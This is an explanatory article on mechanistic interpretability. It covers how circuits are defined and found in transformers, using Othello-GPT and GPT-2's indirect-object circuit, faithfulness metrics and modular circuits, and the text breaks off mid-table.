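# Modular circuits in neural networks: what counts as a circuit and how to find one from component attributions

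## Transformers, probes and the Othello model

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable computation. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network implements from the millions or billions of numbers that training produced. Early work on language models mostly traced circuits all the way from the input text to the prediction, because the two ends are the easiest places to interpret. In 2023 Neel Nanda argued, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, for starting in the middle. If a network represents something recognisable partway through its computation, researchers can study the circuits that produce that representation separately from the circuits that use it. Nanda called these modular circuits. His example was Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts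 moves in the board game Othello.

### The parts of a transformer

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, the tokens are words or fragments of words, and the vocabulary often has about 50,000 tokens. At each position, the network outputs a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

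A transformer first uses a lookup table, the embedding, to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in Othello-GPT). GPT models add to this a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The result passes through a stack of layers, each made up of a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). A linear map, the unembedding, then converts the final vector at each position into logits.

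Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* splits a head's work into two computations. The first determines how much to take from each position. The head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, then converts the results into weights that add up to one. The second determines what to take. The head uses the weights to average "value" vectors from the same positions, then maps the average back to the model's full width. Because heads take nothing from later positions, the network's computation at position 20 depends only on the first 20 tokens.

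The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, usually four times as many as the vector has entries. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and outputs its own fixed vector scaled by the result.

### The residual stream as a sum

Each of these components reads from a running vector at its token position and adds its output to that same vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

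At any depth, then, the stream is the embedding plus the output of every earlier component. In a toy network with one head and one MLP layer it has three terms:

$$x = e + a + m$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a$ the head's output and $m$ the MLP's. Suppose we want to read a single number from $x$ by projecting it onto some direction $d$, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections:

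$$d \cdot x = d \cdot e + d \cdot a + d \cdot m$$

In a two-dimensional example, the embedding vector is $e = (1, 0)$, the attention head's output is $a = (-2, 1)$, the MLP's output is $m = (0.5, 2)$ and the probe direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot products of $e$, $a$ and $m$ with $d$ are 0.6, −0.4 and 1.9, which add up to a probe reading of 2.1. Most of the reading comes from the MLP, and the head lowers it slightly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that any linear function of the residual stream splits up this way, so one can trace a reading back to the components that wrote it. In Othello-GPT, the final sum has one embedding term, 64 head terms and 8 MLP terms, and each MLP term splits again into its neurons.

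The arithmetic is exact, but it counts only what each component adds directly. The MLP in the toy network computed $m$ after reading $e + a$. If the head's output made the neurons fire, the head is partly responsible for the 1.9, even though its direct contribution is −0.4. Normalisation is a smaller complication. Before a layer or the unembedding reads the stream, the network rescales the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the terms together. This does not affect a projection taken from the raw stream, but splitting a logit into shares requires holding the scale fixed.

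### Directions, probes and interventions

The useful choices of $d$ are directions that correspond to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this square is empty". The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A decent argument for it is that components read the stream through linear maps, so any of them can read a feature stored along a direction with one projection. Nanda and colleagues nonetheless called the hypothesis controversial in 2023. A known difficulty is that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

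The usual way to look for a direction is to train a linear probe, a tool that Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the vector $x$ at some layer, labels each example with the true value of the feature, and fits a matrix $W$ so that

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

predicts the label. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each row of $W$ is a learned direction, and the score for a class, before the softmax, is the projection of $x$ onto that row. So the three-term sum applies to probe scores as well.

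An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the method's correlational nature among its standing criticisms, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), repeats the warning. The probe may also be doing the computation itself. Nanda gives the extreme case of a "probe" so powerful that it extracts the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from scratch. A linear probe has little capacity for that, but it can do better than a trivial guess even when the network is untrained. In *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Othello-GPT, linear probes fitted to a copy of the network with random weights misread 27 to 29 per cent of squares, compared with 47 per cent for always answering "empty".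 A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence only when compared with a baseline of this kind.

To find out what the network uses, one has to interfere with it. Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and measuring what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average, random values or the component's output on another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) groups all of these as ways of corrupting an activation. Zero is the crudest because the component may never have output anything like it during training, so later components can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

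Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run of the network with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the result. In practice, researchers repeat the swap across many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

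### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Four discs, two black and two white, start in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square where it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. Discs never leave the board, so a filled square stays filled, but the disc on it can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move at the far end of a line.

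Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of such games to predict the next move from the moves so far. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board, and its starting weights do not encode that squares such as B4 and C4 are adjacent. Each token identifies only the square, so the network has to infer which colour was played.

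The version that nearly everyone studies was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal play. Random play contains no strategy, so the network can learn only which moves are legal. On games held back from training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising transcripts cannot account for this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

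The figure slightly overstates how well the model does, because it counts only the single most likely move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summed the probability the network gives to illegal moves and found that it grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

| Property | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Layers | 8 |
| Attention heads | 8 per layer, 64 in all |
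| MLP neurons | 2,048 per layer, 16,384 in all |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 |
| Parameters | about 25 million |
| Longest input | 59 moves |

Legality depends on the current board, which is presumably why the network comes to represent one. It is easy to work out which squares are empty, since apart from the four centre squares, which are filled from the start, a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared. Working out the colour of the disc on a filled square is harder. An Othello program would normally keep a board in memory and update it after every move, but a transformer cannot do this in a single pass, because all positions go through layer 1 together, then layer 2, and so on. A head in layer 6 can read what the first five layers wrote at earlier positions, but not what layer 6 or any later layer writes there. Suppose the board after move 19 is complete at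 the end of layer 5. Layer 6 is then the first that could update it for move 20, layer 7 could handle move 21, and layer 8, the last layer, could handle move 22. Nanda and colleagues note that such a scheme would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60. With only eight layers, the network has to compute the board at every position in parallel, using the moves and any partial results that lower layers have written at earlier positions.

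### A good test case and a poor stand-in

Othello is convenient for testing a proposed circuit because a short program can compute the true board after any list of moves. Researchers can label every square at every position in as many games as they like, then check the circuit against those labels. Nobody has a comparable answer key for what a language model ought to represent halfway through a sentence. The board is also an intermediate quantity, since it appears in neither the input nor the output. Linear probes can read it from the residual stream, provided the squares are labeled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than black and white. When Li and colleagues edited the activations so that a probe decoded a different board, the model's predictions changed to match that board, which shows that the representation has a causal role.

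The result also does not seem to be a quirk of one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them induce the layout of the board. This is evidence about what such networks represent, but it leaves open whether they compute the layout with similar components.

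Othello-GPT has serious shortcomings as a model of a language model, and Nanda lists several himself. Othello is a far simpler world than the one language describes, and the task has a known exact solution. Othello-GPT is also probably larger than its task requires, whereas language models are always too small for theirs, even GPT-3 (2020), which has 96 layers and about seven thousand times as many parameters. Othello-GPT needs only 124 directions to represent the board, one for the colour of each of the 64 squares and one for the emptiness of each of the 60 playable squares, and these fit comfortably into its 512 dimensions. A language model has much more to keep track of and must crowd its features together, so a method that finds clean directions in Othello-GPT may find less clean ones elsewhere.

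Two further oddities of Othello-GPT come from its training. The first is that it learned with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so may encourage redundancy. Nanda saw hints of this when he patched one part of the network and the last MLP layer partly compensated. If so, a patch can have a small effect even when the patched component was doing a lot. The second is that its training games were synthetic. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and it does much worse, with 5.17 per cent of its top predictions illegal. Later work by Vafa and colleagues, as summarised by Cao and colleagues, found that the championship version can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. The synthetic model had unusually plentiful and balanced data, so findings about it may not hold for networks trained on other data.

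Still, the Othello model is an excellent place to test a method for finding circuits. The network represents the board even though it was never given one. It must compute the board from the moves, using its 64 heads and 16,384 neurons, each of which adds its output to the same sum. The questions are which of these components compute the board and whether together they count as a circuit.

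## What counts as a circuit

Researchers use the word "circuit" in at least three senses, so the same heads and neurons in Othello-GPT may be a circuit in one sense and not in another. Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the term in *Zoom In* (2020), where a circuit consists of features joined by weights, so every node has a meaning. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes such a circuit as units that compute features from other features in a way people could, in theory, understand from the weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) gives the example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, in which some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles.

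Most work on language models uses a looser definition. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers can include a head without knowing what it represents. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task, so what counts as a circuit depends on how researchers draw the graph, select edges and measure performance.

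The forum post *What is a circuit?* suggests that a circuit is a sequence of operations on features, and that where in the network the operations happen matters less. For example, if two separate groups of heads each find the repeated name in a sentence and suppress it, the two subgraphs carry out the same sequence of operations. A single subgraph can also fit two different algorithms equally well. Méloux and colleagues therefore require a full explanation to include both a subgraph and a mapping from its activations to the variables of an algorithm. The mapping is consistent if running the network for a step and then translating its activations gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for a step.

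### Running part of a network

The subgraph sense is the easiest to define precisely. Shi and colleagues represent a network as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. Each node in $V$ is an operation, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, and an edge in $E$ from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ uses $u$'s output. Since every component reads the residual stream, nearly every component has an edge to every later one. A circuit $C$ keeps the input nodes, the output nodes and some of the edges between them. A modular circuit fits this definition only if one treats an intermediate activation as the input or the output.

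The nodes that the other edges lead to still need inputs, so the experimenter has to supply replacement values, as in any ablation. These often come from a run on an altered prompt. For example, a model that reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. If the altered prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, its activations still reflect the rest of the sentence but no longer carry the requirement that the number be above 73.

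Let $M(x)$ be the full network's output on input $x$, and $C(x)$ the output when only the circuit's edges carry their true values. Let $s$ be a score for the task, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The circuit is faithful within a tolerance $\delta$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big|\,s(M(x),y) - s(C(x),y)\,\big| \le \delta$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and the average runs over the task's examples. The whole network always passes, with a gap of zero, so the definition is interesting only for small subgraphs. It also leaves the researcher to choose the graph, the task and its score, the replacement values and $\delta$.

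### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The standard example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

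A simple algorithm for the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. To see whether GPT-2 does something similar, the researchers worked backwards from the logits using path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent along chosen paths with activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. A large drop in the lead meant that the path carried information the task needed. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on, until they had 26 heads in seven classes.

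| Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | Send a similar signal, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
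| Name Mover Heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over if the Name Mover Heads stop working |

Evidence beyond large effects supports these roles. For instance, the researchers checked whether the three Name Mover Heads copy names in general by passing many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it, and this prediction held. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again made the model prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With a control sentence that mentioned John again instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

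The circuit contains no MLPs because the researchers left all of them active. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 moves names around, given whatever the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is one of three criteria by which Wang and colleagues judged their circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average lead of the right name in the full model, and $F(C)$ the average lead when the circuit runs alone, with every other head output replaced by its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which was 0.46. This is 13 per cent of the full model's lead of 3.56, so people often describe the circuit as 87 per cent faithful. This measure is more lenient than the definition above,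 which averages the size of the difference on each sentence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. A circuit that overshoots by two logits on half the sentences and undershoots by two on the rest would have a gap of zero by Wang's measure and two by the other.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

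$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. To see why this adds anything, imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each is perfectly faithful alone. But if $K$ is the whole of the first circuit, removing it from the first circuit leaves nothing, while removing it from the model leaves the second circuit working. The first circuit is therefore incomplete.

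Minimality rules out passengers. For every node $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ has to matter at least once some other nodes are gone. The combined pair of identical circuits passes this test, because each node in one circuit becomes essential when the other circuit is missing.

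GPT-2 resembles this imaginary model. When the researchers knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the lead fell by only 5 per cent because other heads started copying the name. The researchers added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, and the other four did various things, such as copying both names. The researchers guess that dropout caused this redundancy, and it may also have caused the redundancy in Othello-GPT.

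Whether the backup heads belong to the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so the reason to include them is completeness rather than faithfulness. A description of how GPT-2 finishes an ordinary sentence can probably leave them out, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour by deleting heads needs to include them.

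Even with the backups, the circuit fails the completeness criterion. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but a greedy search for high-scoring subsets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead, so something outside the 26 heads evidently contributes too. The circuit does better on minimality. Every node changes the lead by at least 1 per cent of its original size for some choice of $K$, although this is a low threshold.

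### Six published circuits under test

A faithfulness score means little without something to compare it to. Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests and ran them on six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from known programs, so the correct circuits are known. The other four came from trained models: the indirect-object circuit, a greater-than circuit for the date task above, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, and a docstring circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

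For the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on roughly 40 to 60 per cent of inputs. For the independence test, the model's score with the circuit removed should have no statistical relation to its normal score. For the minimality test, removing any of the circuit's original edges should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit, since an edge on that path is presumably irrelevant.

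| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Equivalence is a strict test, because a circuit that performs even slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails it. Failing minimality is more informative. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges, and the indirect-object circuit about 20 per cent, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing equivalence or independence also needs cautious interpretation, because it means only that the test found no significant difference or relation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

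The circuits that failed still contain parts of the network that matter a great deal for the task, although they don't capture exactly the right set. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, knocking out the circuit also did more damage than knocking out an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the network.

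### When the measurement decides the membership

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in any ablation experiment: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what replacement values to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven well-known studies each used a different combination.

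These choices greatly changed the indirect-object circuit's score of 87 per cent. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it, and some combinations of choices put it above 100 per cent or below zero. The version that uses edges at specific token positions is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, but its median score was well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

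Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They also found that the percentages varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves nothing like the model.

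Which edges belong to a circuit can depend on how they are ablated, and the differences are not just noise around a true circuit. One of their examples is a Tracr model that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the edge is not part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros (zero ablation) destroys the position information, so by that test the edge is part of the circuit. An earlier evaluation of automated search methods had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, while the methods themselves used values from other inputs. When the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the methods,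 all three recovered it perfectly.

The kind of ablation partly determines which question a circuit answers. In the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros would bring into the circuit whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that behavior and isolates the choice between names. The circuit also depends on the threshold for keeping an edge, which is arbitrary. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount, and its inventors tried a range of amounts instead of arguing for one. The minimality test of Shi and colleagues uses a more principled threshold, the effect of removing an edge that is presumably irrelevant.

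### Circuits with guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires a proof, rather than a test on sampled inputs, that the gap between circuit and model stays within $\delta$ for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. It defines a similar guarantee for the replacement values, which may be any activations the network could produce on inputs from a chosen region. To check the condition, the paper joins the network and its circuit into one larger network and runs a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output.

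The proofs showed that circuits that are faithful on sampled inputs often fail on nearby ones. Only 19 per cent of the circuits that passed on sampled inputs stayed faithful across the surrounding region on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46.5 per cent did on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On MNIST, the proven circuits were only slightly larger, at about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took roughly ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. These experiments used small vision networks, and current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

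Hadad and colleagues also show how much the word "minimal" can conceal. Consider a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

Here $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the result is $x_2$. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also computes $x_2$, and removing any one member breaks it, but it is not minimal because $v_1$ works alone. The set $\{v_2, v_4\}$ passes the stricter test that no smaller part of it works.

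A simple greedy search, which drops components one at a time, finds a circuit of this stricter kind if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. GPT-2 does not seem to satisfy that condition under the usual measures. Shi and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit sometimes rises and sometimes falls as they remove edges, and they offer as an explanation the heads that push the output away from the correct answer.

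### Two circuits for one behaviour

In the toy network, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ share no components, and each reproduces the output exactly. The first passes $x_2$ along, while the second computes $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and cancels $x_1$. Preferring the smaller set would select $\{v_1\}$, but it would not show that the network uses $\{v_1\}$ rather than $\{v_2, v_4\}$, since both run on every input.

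Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 subgraphs that computed it perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. The problem remained when they started from the algorithm instead of the subgraph. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted the network's activations perfectly, even under intervention.

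Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more tasks per neuron, so perhaps their circuits are less ambiguous than those of a network that computes only XOR.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits are not unique. They searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that solve the indirect-object task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The searches found two subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500, each with 100 per cent accuracy. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of their combined distinct edges. Chen and colleagues call that close to chance, although two random sets of these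 sizes would share only about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every result.

Their theoretical explanation follows from the residual stream being a sum. A readout adds up contributions from thousands of edges, and with so many terms, quite different subsets can have nearly the same total. Small differences between totals do not change the answer if the right name only has to score higher than the alternatives.

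That last condition is also the weak point of the experiment. Accuracy measures only which of two names scores higher, and that is much easier to match than the model's full output. When Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with a loss based on the whole vocabulary, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when the loss was based on the task alone. The overlap also depended on the type of ablation. ACDC runs that replaced activations with those from altered prompts had 174 edges in common, out of 608 that any run selected. Runs that replaced activations with zeros had 302 in common, out of 6,951.

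Their smallest subgraph may solve the task by using an attention head in a way the intact model does not. It has three edges, running from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Alone, it picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The head is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the score of the name they attend to. With its queries and keys cut off from the input, it should attend equally to every earlier token. It would then suppress John twice and Mary once, leaving Mary, the correct name, ahead. The three edges do matter in some way in the full model, since removing any two of them cuts its accuracy to about 31 per cent, although removing any one has almost no effect.

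Chen and colleagues also claim that no core set of edges is indispensable. Excluding the three edges reduced accuracy on the whole task to 52 per cent, which suggests the opposite. But good circuits reappeared when they split the task by the order of the names. This argument seems weak because, if the answer is always the first name mentioned, a circuit can succeed by copying that name without identifying the indirect object.

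Makou and colleagues found the same variety of subgraphs but concluded that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs for a single mechanism. In the operations sense of the word, these subgraphs would be one circuit. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, but the tokens varied from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different. However, edges found with one kind of token also improved performance on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

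*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on neurons in pretrained models from three families. It tested every subset of a small group of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Circuits in language models are therefore not always unique, but how common the alternatives are varies with the model's confidence and with how demanding the test is.

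Whether it matters that several circuits can explain the same behaviour is partly a philosophical question. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. An explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough. But a high faithfulness score is not enough to show that a researcher has found *the* circuit for a task.

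### Heads, neurons, features or directions

All of these results also depend on how the nodes and edges are defined. A circuit defined as a set of attention heads doesn't specify which of each head's connections matter. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge, which is closer to how most studies test circuits. The second approach inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it can restore most of the network.

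Circuits with smaller nodes are more detailed but generalise less well from one example to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, because circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits of individual neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. An MLP layer may therefore appear in a circuit mainly because the model needs that layer for most tasks.

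Using features as nodes would return to Olah's sense of the word and make the diagram meaningful from the start, but the features are hard to find. Researchers can train a probe for a feature they already have in mind, or train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. According to a reply to *What is a circuit?*, different methods are likely to find different features. Any features the method misses or gets wrong will also be missing or wrong in the circuit.

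It is also possible to divide a head without training anything. A head's attention score between a query position with stream vector $x$ and a key position with stream vector $y$ is, apart from scaling, $x^\top W y$, where $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites this as

$$x^\top W y = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot y)$$

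Each term pairs one direction $u_i$ at the query position with one direction $v_i$ at the key position, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. A single head might use one pair to match names and another to match positions. A circuit made of whole heads could not distinguish these two uses. But the directions come from the weights alone, so some may not correspond to features.

ACC++, a method by Franco and colleagues (2026), uses this decomposition to trace a circuit for each prompt in a single run of the model, without patching. Makou and colleagues report that the indirect-object circuits it finds fall into recurring families of prompts, which may help explain why an average over prompts hides so much variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that averaging scores over a dataset assumes the model handles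 every example the same way. The usual procedure returns one circuit even when the model does not.

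## What makes a circuit modular

A circuit is modular, in Nanda's sense, if it starts or ends at an intermediate activation. A circuit that runs from the input tokens to the output logits, like the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, is end-to-end. In Othello-GPT, a circuit that takes in the moves and produces "C4 is mine" would be modular, and so would one that takes in the board and produces a high logit for a legal move.

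Nanda compares interpretability to recovering source code from a compiled program. An end-to-end analysis treats the code as one long listing and works out which lines a given behaviour doesn't need. A modular analysis looks for the variables. Once we know what a variable holds, we can study the code that sets it and the code that reads it separately, like functions in a program. Researchers had already taken the modular approach with image models. They found neurons that represented curves, then studied how the network computed curves and how it combined them to detect car wheels and cars.

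Nanda hopes that modular circuits will be shallower than end-to-end ones, ideally so shallow that one can study a single head or neuron by itself. Nanda also hopes they will be composable, so that someone who has worked out how Othello-GPT computes the board can reuse that result when studying any of the 60 possible moves. Reusing parts this way might also help predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs, where known parts combine in new ways.

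Cutting any end-to-end circuit at any layer produces two parts that meet the literal definition of a modular circuit, but the cut is useful only under further conditions.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nanda does not set out his case as a list, but it seems to need these four steps:

1. The network forms intermediate features that people can interpret.
2. Researchers can find the directions that encode those features.
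3. Downstream circuits depend on upstream circuits only through those directions.
4. Researchers can therefore study each circuit alone and combine the results.

Othello-GPT forms interpretable features, at least for the board, but other networks may not. Nanda guesses that an explicit model of the world uses many of a language model's parameters and much of its residual stream, so the language model will form one only where it improves prediction enough to justify using that capacity. In his chess example, a model can find where a piece stands by looking up that piece's most recent move, and it may never represent the board as a whole, in which case the circuit could not be divided at a board representation.

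Finding a direction does not show that later components use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained Othello models of different depths and found that even shallow ones encode the board linearly, but deeper ones make better causal use of that encoding. A probe could therefore accurately recover the board from a direction that a shallow model barely uses.

### Screening off

The most important condition for modularity is that downstream circuits depend on upstream ones *only* through the interface. In statistical terms, the feature at the interface must screen off the rest of the upstream computation, meaning that once you know the feature's value, knowing the rest doesn't help you predict what happens downstream.

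To state this more exactly, split the residual stream where the two circuits meet into $x_I$, its part along the interface directions, and $x_R$, everything else. Let $D$ be the output of the downstream circuit, such as the logit for one move. The condition is

$$D(x_I + x_R) = D(x_I + x_R')$$

for any two remainders $x_R$ and $x_R'$ that the network produces on real inputs. In other words, an experimenter could keep the interface, copy everything else from a different run, and see no change in $D$. The remainder can carry plenty of information for other circuits, provided that this one doesn't read it. If the downstream circuit reads several token positions, the condition has to cover the stream at all of them. In a real transformer the equality can only be approximate, if only because normalisation rescales the interface by an amount that depends on the remainder.

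A side channel is any other route by which upstream information reaches the downstream circuit. Imagine a small language model that has to choose between "is" and "are". An upstream circuit works out whether the subject is plural and writes $s = 1$ for plural or $s = -1$ for singular along one direction. Another component does the same for the nearest noun, writing $n$ along a different direction. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" comes out as

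$$L = 2s + n$$

| Prompt | $s$ | $n$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
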